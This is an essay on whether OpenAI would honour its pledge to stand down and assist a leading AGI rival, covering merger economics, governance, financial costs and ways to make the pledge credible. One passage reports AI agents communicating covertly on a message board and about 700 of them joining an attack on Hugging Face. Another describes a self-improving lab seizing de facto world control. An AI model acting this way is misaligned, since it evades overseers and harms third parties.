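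If every developer obeyed strict limits, companies would have much less reason to merge, because a careful company would no longer fall behind. So far the limits are only a proposal. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, dismissed OpenAI's statement as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair, since OpenAI proposes that developers demonstrate their safeguards. But there is no first limit yet and no one to enforce it, so OpenAI has not yet offered a working alternative to the pledge.

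### How big a lead would a merger create?

Pooling chips might not put a merged project far ahead, though supporters of a merger often talk as if it would. Suppose three equally large developers merge, and the effective computing power behind the best models (chips and better algorithms together) grows tenfold a year. Tripling the chips is then worth a little under six months of progress. If effective computing power grows a hundredfold a year because AI is doing the research, tripling the chips is worth less than three months. The same merger therefore gives the project a shorter lead when progress is fastest, which is also when it would most need the time.

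Sharing the companies' research secrets would add to this lead, while bureaucracy and the loss of teams trying different ideas would reduce it. If the leader merged only with OpenAI, it would at most double its chips, and only if OpenAI had as many as it did. Doubling would add about three and a half months at the tenfold rate. If Google had been one month behind, it would then be between four and five months behind. That is enough time for some extra testing but probably not to solve a hard alignment problem.

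A merger of all the Western developers is more valuable if they are well ahead of everyone else, because it lets them use that lead. If a Chinese developer is only a few weeks behind, the Western companies would give up their competition with one another and still have to hurry.

### Who would be in charge?

Forethought asks what would stop a merged project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. A promise by its directors would not be enough, and neither would a law if the project became more powerful than the government meant to enforce it.

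One answer is to limit the project's role. Forethought suggests that a central project could handle only the initial training of models and the safety testing. It would have to give private companies access to models nearly as good as its best, and the companies would adapt them and compete for customers. A government could also forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. Sharing models would keep some competition among sellers, but the project would still control the most capable ones.

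Another answer is to give other countries physical control over part of the project, as MacAskill's plan does with its kill switches. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which grew out of this later work, looks at whether such a project is desirable and what its best feasible version would be. Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress and does not plan to pursue it further, so its doubts about governing a single project remain largely unresolved.

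A government could instead leave the companies separate and require them to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. Forethought suggests this too, and it is close to the thresholds Altman and Brockman want. The body could abuse its position by favoring one company, but it could only refuse permission, whereas the leaders of a merged project could use the AI themselves.

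A merger under OpenAI's pledge would have none of these protections unless the two companies added them. The merged company would belong to its shareholders, its board could change its policies, and customers would have one fewer alternative. Someone who favors a carefully designed international project could still reasonably oppose that merger.

### Could outsiders catch up?

Having several projects protects people only as long as several remain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself after the first project builds AGI. That project could become powerful enough to be a world government in practice, without anyone having chosen it. Altman described a more aggressive version to his staff, in which the first company with self-improving AI uses its wealth to deprive everyone else of computing power. He called this clearly bad and, according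 to 龙, said he had included it only for completeness.

If a lead like that is coming, one company will end up with a monopoly even if several compete, and the competition will favor the company that took the fewest precautions.

Forethought doesn't think this is inevitable. Rising costs may reduce the number of developers without reducing it to one. If training AGI costs $100 billion and brings in $250 billion, for example, two companies can split the revenue and both make a profit, though three cannot. A government could also make the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best. Or it could make the leader sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its top model. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, those competitors would start about a year behind. If it grew a hundredfold a year, they would start about six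 months behind, but the capability gap would be the same.

These measures work only if the government adopts them before the leader is strong enough to refuse. If it does, several projects can probably survive, and merging them would remove a real protection. If it doesn't, and the leader's AI starts improving itself faster than anyone can copy it, the rest of the world will have to accept whichever project is ahead. OpenAI would then have good reason to help a careful leader early, while its chips and researchers could still affect which project won.

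## Would a developer honor such a pledge?

OpenAI probably wouldn't honor its pledge in full if a close rival met the conditions in the next year or two. Its investors and employees could lose hundreds of billions of dollars, and its leaders distrust the people they would have to help. OpenAI would be more likely to honor the pledge if it fell far behind or ran short of money, but by then it would pose little threat to the leading project.

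### What standing down would cost in late 2026

In early November 2026, investors put $11 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). OpenAI had first sought $1.4 trillion, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), but the lower valuation was still about 25 times its annualized revenue. At that price, investors are mostly paying for what they expect OpenAI to build later. If OpenAI gave up on AGI, it could keep ChatGPT, but a 10% fall in its valuation would cost its shareholders $125 billion.

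Anthropic has made no such pledge, but keeping one would be about as expensive. It went public on November 19 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Value in November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| Annualized revenue, third quarter | $50 billion | About $67 billion |
| Commitments to buy computing | More than $665 billion | At least $475 billion, up to $750 billion with chip leases |
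| Years of revenue needed to pay for them | About 13 | 7 to 11 |

Anthropic's revenue here is four times the $16.8 billion third-quarter figure in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The two companies may count sales differently, but both have promised to spend many years' income on chips and data centers.

These contracts make it hard to save money by stopping. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models and only $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). If a developer in that position stopped training, it would need only about a fifth of its computing. But Anthropic must pay for much of the computing it has ordered even if it goes unused, and it told investors that it "must grow" its customer base rapidly to afford these payments.

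The leading project might take over some of the contracts. Rivals already sell computing power to each other. SpaceXAI is one of Anthropic's suppliers, as Kahn notes, and both companies are still in the race.

The pledge looked much cheaper when OpenAI made it. OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that in 2018 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought developing AGI would take $10 billion. OpenAI's computing commitments alone are now more than 66 times that.

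Employees would lose money too. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. A researcher with $5 million in shares would lose $2.5 million if the company's value halved, and might leave for a developer that was still racing. OpenAI would then have fewer people to lend to the leading project.

### Leaders who distrust each other

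The leaders of the largest American developers have worked together, fallen out and sued each other. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the "intense rivalry" between the two companies.

Some of the hostility dates from when Amodei worked at OpenAI. Sutskever testified about it in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (*ilya sutskever deposition transcript*, copy hosted on LessWrong). Lawyers asked him about a document in which he had written that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever did not know Amodei's exact conditions, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. Brockman, as president, would have a say in whether OpenAI helped Amodei's company.

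Musk would be an even less likely partner. He lost his case against OpenAI in May 2026, after a trial that showed how the founders' partnership had turned into "bitter infighting", according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. His companies have also sued Apple and OpenAI, accusing them of conspiring to monopolize the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September, and a Texas jury will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

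Altman has sounded more conciliatory. In September he said the industry needed to put egos and competition aside to deal with safety risks, Oreskovic reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (2026). Three weeks later, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (2026), he said there was still a gap between OpenAI and Anthropic over regulation.

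Distrust is less of a problem for a sale than for a merger. Anthropic can rent Musk's chips without trusting his judgment about AGI. But if OpenAI helped Anthropic reach AGI first, OpenAI would have to trust Amodei to use it well, and would no longer have a comparable system of its own.

### When standing down is cheap

A developer gives up less by leaving a race it was going to lose. In a made-up example, the winner gets profits worth $2 trillion, and the runner-up would have to spend another $200 billion to stay in the race.

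| Runner-up's chance of winning | Expected profits it gives up | Spending it avoids | Cost of standing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | $900 billion | $200 billion | $700 billion |
| 20% | $400 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| 5% | $100 billion | $200 billion | None: it gains $100 billion |

In the bottom row, a sensible company would quit even if it had made no pledge. But if it has already signed contracts for the $200 billion, quitting would not avoid that spending and would cost it $100 billion. A pledge is therefore cheapest to keep before the developer commits to the next generation of data centers.

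Smaller developers have already stopped competing at the frontier and started assisting a larger company. Inflection raised more than $1 billion and trained its own large models, but found few paying customers. In March 2024 its founders and most of its staff moved to Microsoft, which paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's technology. They moved for business reasons, and their exit made little difference to the leading developers of the time.

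According to Deutscher, Brockman said in November that OpenAI's business had slowed in the first half of 2026 before new models and coding tools revived it. If investors had lost confidence during that slowdown, OpenAI would have faced enormous bills and might have welcomed a merger. Its leaders could then have presented a rescue as the fulfillment of the Charter, but the leading project would have had to decide whether to take on those bills.

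A pledge improves safety the most when the runner-up is close enough to worry the leader. This is also when the runner-up would give up the most by keeping it, as the top row of the table shows.

### Musk's offer to join Tesla

Frontier developers have seriously discussed combining at least twice, and neither discussion led to a merger. In the first, Musk wanted Tesla to absorb OpenAI. According to OpenAI's filing, he first demanded, in 2017, to run a new for-profit company as chief executive, own most of its shares and control its board. He said he needed most of the money because a self-sustaining colony on Mars would cost $80 billion. The other founders refused. In late 2017 and again in early 2018, he proposed that OpenAI become part of Tesla, which would fund its research and which he said was the only company that could hope to compete with Google.

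This is one side's account in a bitter lawsuit, though it quotes Musk's emails at length. According to it, he wanted to beat Google and be in charge. A merger for those reasons would have intensified the race by giving a trailing developer more money.

The founders' response is more useful for judging the pledge. They turned Musk down because they did not think a company he controlled should develop AGI. This was about two months before they published the Charter, when OpenAI was behind DeepMind and badly needed money. Tesla was not the leading project, so they were not breaking the promise they were about to make. But they evidently cared a great deal about who would control AGI, and they would probably have judged a project that was actually in the lead the same way.

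### The weekend talks with Anthropic

The second discussion took place in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Sutskever, then a board member, testified that on Saturday, November 18, or possibly the next day, another director, Helen Toner, told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who expressed excitement and described practical difficulties.

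Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and, when asked why, said only, "I just didn't want to." He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, and that none of them opposed it. The talks ended very soon after they began because Anthropic had raised practical obstacles, though he did not know what they were. Marketing AI Institute guesses that they involved each company's agreements with its investors.

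Accounts conflict on who started the merger talks. Reuters reported that OpenAI's board approached Amodei, who turned down both the merger and Altman's job. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or the reverse. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner publicly disputed his account after the transcript came out. Sutskever was on the call and testified under oath, but he was remembering a chaotic weekend almost two years later. He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

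Whoever made the first call, the directors were trying to solve a leadership crisis. In his testimony about the talks, Sutskever did not mention the Charter or a dangerous race. OpenAI also had the better-known models at the time, so the leader would have been joining the follower. Still, a majority of OpenAI's board apparently took a merger with a major rival seriously, and the directors discussed it despite investors' potential losses. This is the best evidence that a nonprofit board might keep the pledge.

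More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed it too. He testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about Altman's removal. If the merger had gone ahead that week, Anthropic might have acquired OpenAI's computers but very few of its researchers.

### The merger that did happen

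SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. The share exchange valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk argued that AI would need more electricity than Earth could easily supply and that SpaceX could put data centers in orbit. The deal also gave xAI, which was spending heavily, a richer parent company.

Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so the deal did not require anyone to hand power to a rival. He had combined X, formerly Twitter, with xAI a year earlier. The SpaceX deal also did not reduce the number of frontier developers, because SpaceX was not one. It gave xAI, a trailing developer, more money and a plan for more computing power, much as Musk had once hoped Tesla would do for OpenAI.

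### What happened to comparable promises

AI developers have made other promises that were easy to keep at first but became harder to keep as the technology improved, and most of those did not last.

| Promise | What keeping it would cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft loses its rights when OpenAI builds AGI | Microsoft's access to the most valuable technology | The companies dropped it in April 2026 |
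| OpenAI caps investors' profits | Everything above the cap | OpenAI removed it in October 2025 |
| OpenAI gives a safety team 20% of its computing | A fifth of the chips it had secured by July 2023 | Former insiders said the team never got it |
| Anthropic holds back models until safeguards are ready | Possibly its place in the race | Anthropic loosened it in February 2026 |
| Google builds no AI for weapons | Military contracts | Google dropped it in February 2025 |
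| OpenAI pauses work on a model with dangerous abilities | Some delay | OpenAI paused some work in 2026 |
| Biologists suspend risky genetic experiments | Several months' research | They kept it in 1974 and 1975 |

OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated the Microsoft clause without breaking it, as Willison described in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built AGI. In February 2026 they announced that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later, before the panel had to decide anything, they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would no longer depend on its technological progress, and Willison concluded that the clause was dead.

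The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was supposed to keep AGI out of one company's commercial control, which would have benefited the public. But only OpenAI and Microsoft were parties to the contract, so they could trade the clause away. OpenAI could change its stop-and-assist pledge even more easily, because no other company would have to agree.

The profit cap would have cost investors more. Brockman had written that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would go to the world. In the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit 26% of them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the old caps would have let investors take up to about $272 billion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $2 trillion, the nonprofit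 would have received more than $1.7 trillion under those caps. With 26% of the shares, it would get $520 billion. (The comparison is rough, since investors who joined later would have had claims of their own, and the nonprofit may yet receive more shares.)

OpenAI argued that it needed a more conventional structure to raise money. Mowshowitz replies that it could have offered new investors uncapped shares without lifting the caps on earlier ones. He has a point, though Microsoft could block the restructuring and had no reason to approve one that kept its own cap. The cap was in a contract, unlike the pledge, and it still disappeared once OpenAI was valuable enough for it to matter. Mowshowitz also noticed that the pledge survived the restructuring. He did not expect a merger with Anthropic but called the clause "a nice extra bit of optionality".

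Anthropic and Google both explained their retreats partly by competition. Anthropic thought that pausing alone would do little good if less careful developers carried on, and Google pointed to a global contest for leadership in AI. OpenAI's pledge is meant to apply when developers are competing, so OpenAI could less credibly use competition as an excuse for breaking it. It could still argue that if it stopped competing, a third developer would take its place.

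### Promises that developers kept

OpenAI followed through on part of its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. When its Astra model approached a "critical" level of hacking ability, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing, as Not For Private Gain acknowledges. This restraint probably cost OpenAI a good deal of money.

The same episode also showed the risk of leaving the details of a commitment for later, as OpenAI did with stopping and assisting. OpenAI had not yet written down the safeguards a critical model would need, so it promised to update the framework before any model reached that level. It classified Astra as critical without making that update, and Not For Private Gain describes the safeguards OpenAI adopted as improvised. If a rival came close to AGI, OpenAI might likewise have to work out during an emergency what it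 had promised to do.

In July 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Laboratories appear to have complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in February 1975. But the pause was short, it applied to everyone, and few of the scientists had investors. An AI developer standing down for a rival would have none of these advantages.

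### How do companies score on voluntary commitments?

The best systematic evidence comes from Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Sixteen companies had signed eight commitments that the Biden administration negotiated from 2023. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights, and reporting what models can and cannot do. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met each item.

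OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the companies averaged 17%, and eleven scored zero.

The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, and security teams have good reasons not to publish their methods, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The scores therefore measure openness about compliance as well as compliance. If OpenAI had secretly prepared to carry out its pledge, it would get no credit in a study like this one, and outsiders have no better way of finding out.

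OpenAI's 83% on the White House commitments is an encouraging sign that it is willing to do what it has publicly agreed to do, but it doesn't mean there is an 83% chance that OpenAI would stand down. Those commitments were mostly to do things that a responsible developer would want to do anyway, and a company could meet all of them while trying to win.

### What could still make OpenAI keep it?

OpenAI's nonprofit can replace the company's directors, though most of those directors also sit on the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has a narrower but more independent role. When it makes safety decisions, it may not consider shareholders' returns, competitive pressure or market timing, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the agreement with California. A committee that followed those rules could recommend standing down without explaining how OpenAI would cover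 its costs. Mowshowitz expects the nonprofit's control to erode anyway, because powerful people will keep trying to remove it.

If its founders wanted to keep such a promise, Anthropic would be better placed to do so. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and is held by a company belonging to the seven founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. If the founders and the trust agreed to stop competing, ordinary investors could not outvote them. But the founders could also use that share to block a merger the public might want.

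**Staff** at an AI developer have more power than most employees because the best researchers are hard to replace. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to a race between it and OpenAI. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. If a few hundred OpenAI researchers threatened to resign unless the company honored its Charter, the directors would have to listen.

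However, OpenAI's staff have used this power on a large scale only once, in November 2023, when they wanted Altman back. At the time they held shares they hoped to sell soon, and they have more to lose now. Employees are also more likely to leave one at a time, as Coxon did, which gradually leaves the company to people comfortable with the race.

Fear of embarrassment could also push OpenAI to honor its pledge. Altman has said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). If a rival pulled clearly ahead and OpenAI sped up, journalists could quote that remark beside the Charter. But a company can tolerate a lot of bad publicity when avoiding it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The March 2026 argument that OpenAI should already surrender does not seem to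 have changed the company's behavior.

Fear is a more powerful motive, because directors and executives would be among the victims of a catastrophe. Suppose an executive owns $1 billion in shares and believes that standing down would halve their value but cut the risk of human extinction from 20% to 12%. Very few people would accept an extra 8% chance of dying, along with everyone they know, to protect $500 million. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead no matter what "seems absurd" if you take the stakes seriously.

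But people who fear AI do not always stop building it. Hubinger thinks that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and that there is a greater than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. He still works there and believes the company is trying its best. An OpenAI executive could be just as frightened and conclude that the safest course is for OpenAI to win. The US government might encourage that view. According to Curi and colleagues, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America could not pause because China would not.

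### What would make the promise believable?

OpenAI could fix many of the pledge's weaknesses now, while nobody knows who will need the pledge. Each fix would address a different problem.

| Device | Weakness it repairs | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Outside judge | OpenAI decides whether its own obligation applies | The judge needs access to rivals' secrets |
| Terms agreed in advance | Nobody knows what "assisting" means | The agreement could break antitrust law |
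| Share of the leader's profits | Standing down costs too much | The leader has to agree to pay |
| Reciprocal pledges | Only OpenAI takes the risk | Being ahead becomes more valuable |
| Verification | The leader cannot tell whether OpenAI has stopped | Inspectors could miss hidden work |
| Forfeit | OpenAI loses little by breaking its word | The sum would have to be enormous |

The outside judge should be able to open an inquiry without waiting for OpenAI. Under the October 2025 deal with Microsoft, the expert panel could act only after OpenAI had declared that it had built AGI. If the pledge copied that design, OpenAI could avoid a decision indefinitely by saying nothing about a rival's progress. A better panel would review all the frontier developers every six months and publish whether each part of the trigger had been met.

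Agreeing terms in advance would have helped in 2023, when two companies tried to discuss a merger over a weekend. They could have settled beforehand which investors had to consent, who would take over the computing contracts and what would happen to employees' shares. In return, the leading project could also promise to spend the time it gains on safety. Without that promise, OpenAI might give up its own work and the leader might use OpenAI's chips to go faster.

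**A share of the profits** could make standing down worthwhile for OpenAI's investors. In the example of a $2 trillion prize, suppose there are only two developers, and the runner-up has a 45% chance of winning. That chance is worth $900 billion, but standing down saves the runner-up $200 billion in spending on the race, so its net loss is $700 billion. A 35% share of the prize would cover that loss, and a 40% share, or $800 billion, would leave it $100 billion better off. The leader would keep $1.2 trillion, which is also $100 billion more than it could expect from its 55% chance of winning. Both gains come from the runner-up's saved spending. A lower risk of disaster would make the deal better still. To an antitrust lawyer, however, the deal would look like one competitor paying another to leave.

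*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) proposed a different way of sharing. A developer would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. Suppose a developer promised 20% of any annual profits above 1% of world output. If the world produced $120 trillion a year, the threshold would be $1.2 trillion. A developer that made $2 trillion would then give away 20% of the remaining $800 billion, or $160 billion. The proposal's main attraction is that the promise costs little to make while such profits seem remote.

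A windfall clause would address a different problem from the profit share paid to a rival. The money would go to humanity as a whole, so OpenAI's investors would still lose if the company stood down. But its directors could be more confident that the public would benefit if another company won, and would have less reason to insist on OpenAI winning. OpenAI's profit cap was a roughly similar promise, and it lasted only until huge profits began to look plausible, so a windfall clause would need to be much harder to amend.

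The OpenAI nonprofit could also sell some of its OpenAI shares and buy shares in Anthropic and Google, both now publicly traded. Nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it becomes richer if OpenAI wins and poorer if OpenAI stands down. If it owned similar amounts of all three companies, its directors would have little financial reason to care which one built AGI. The nonprofit would have to keep the special shares that let it appoint OpenAI's board.

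Reciprocal pledges would answer the complaint that OpenAI is the only developer taking a risk. If two companies with equal chances of leading both signed, each would be as likely to receive help as to give it. They would have to sign soon, because a company that knows it is ahead has no reason to promise to stand down. Anthropic does not seem keen to go first. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, it will slow down only if the whole industry does, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its research.

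Verification would be easiest for the largest training runs, because they need huge numbers of chips and a lot of power. Most developers rent much of their computing from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so inspectors could check what a developer ordered and what it used. However, Google also competes with its customers and might use inspections to learn more about their work than verification requires.

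Inspectors would also have to check what OpenAI's AI agents were doing. Not For Private Gain recounts that in 2026 some agents communicated through an improvised message board for weeks before OpenAI understood its significance. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible. A company in that position could sincerely but wrongly claim that it had stopped its AGI research.

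**A forfeit** would punish a broken promise directly. OpenAI could place shares in a trust, which would give them to an independent charity if the judge ruled that the trigger had come and OpenAI kept racing. To change OpenAI's decision, the forfeit would have to exceed what the company gained by breaking its pledge. In the example, keeping the pledge costs OpenAI $700 billion, so a $50 billion forfeit would be too small. But if the leader paid OpenAI a 30% share of the profits, the remaining cost would fall to $100 billion, and a forfeit slightly larger than that would be enough.

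The trust would also have to be out of OpenAI's reach. The founder of the clothing company Patagonia and his family did something like this when they transferred 98% of its shares to a nonprofit and all of its voting shares to a trust. They cannot take the shares back in a bad year. OpenAI's investors would have to approve a forfeit of that size, and they would be easier to persuade now than after a rival had moved ahead.
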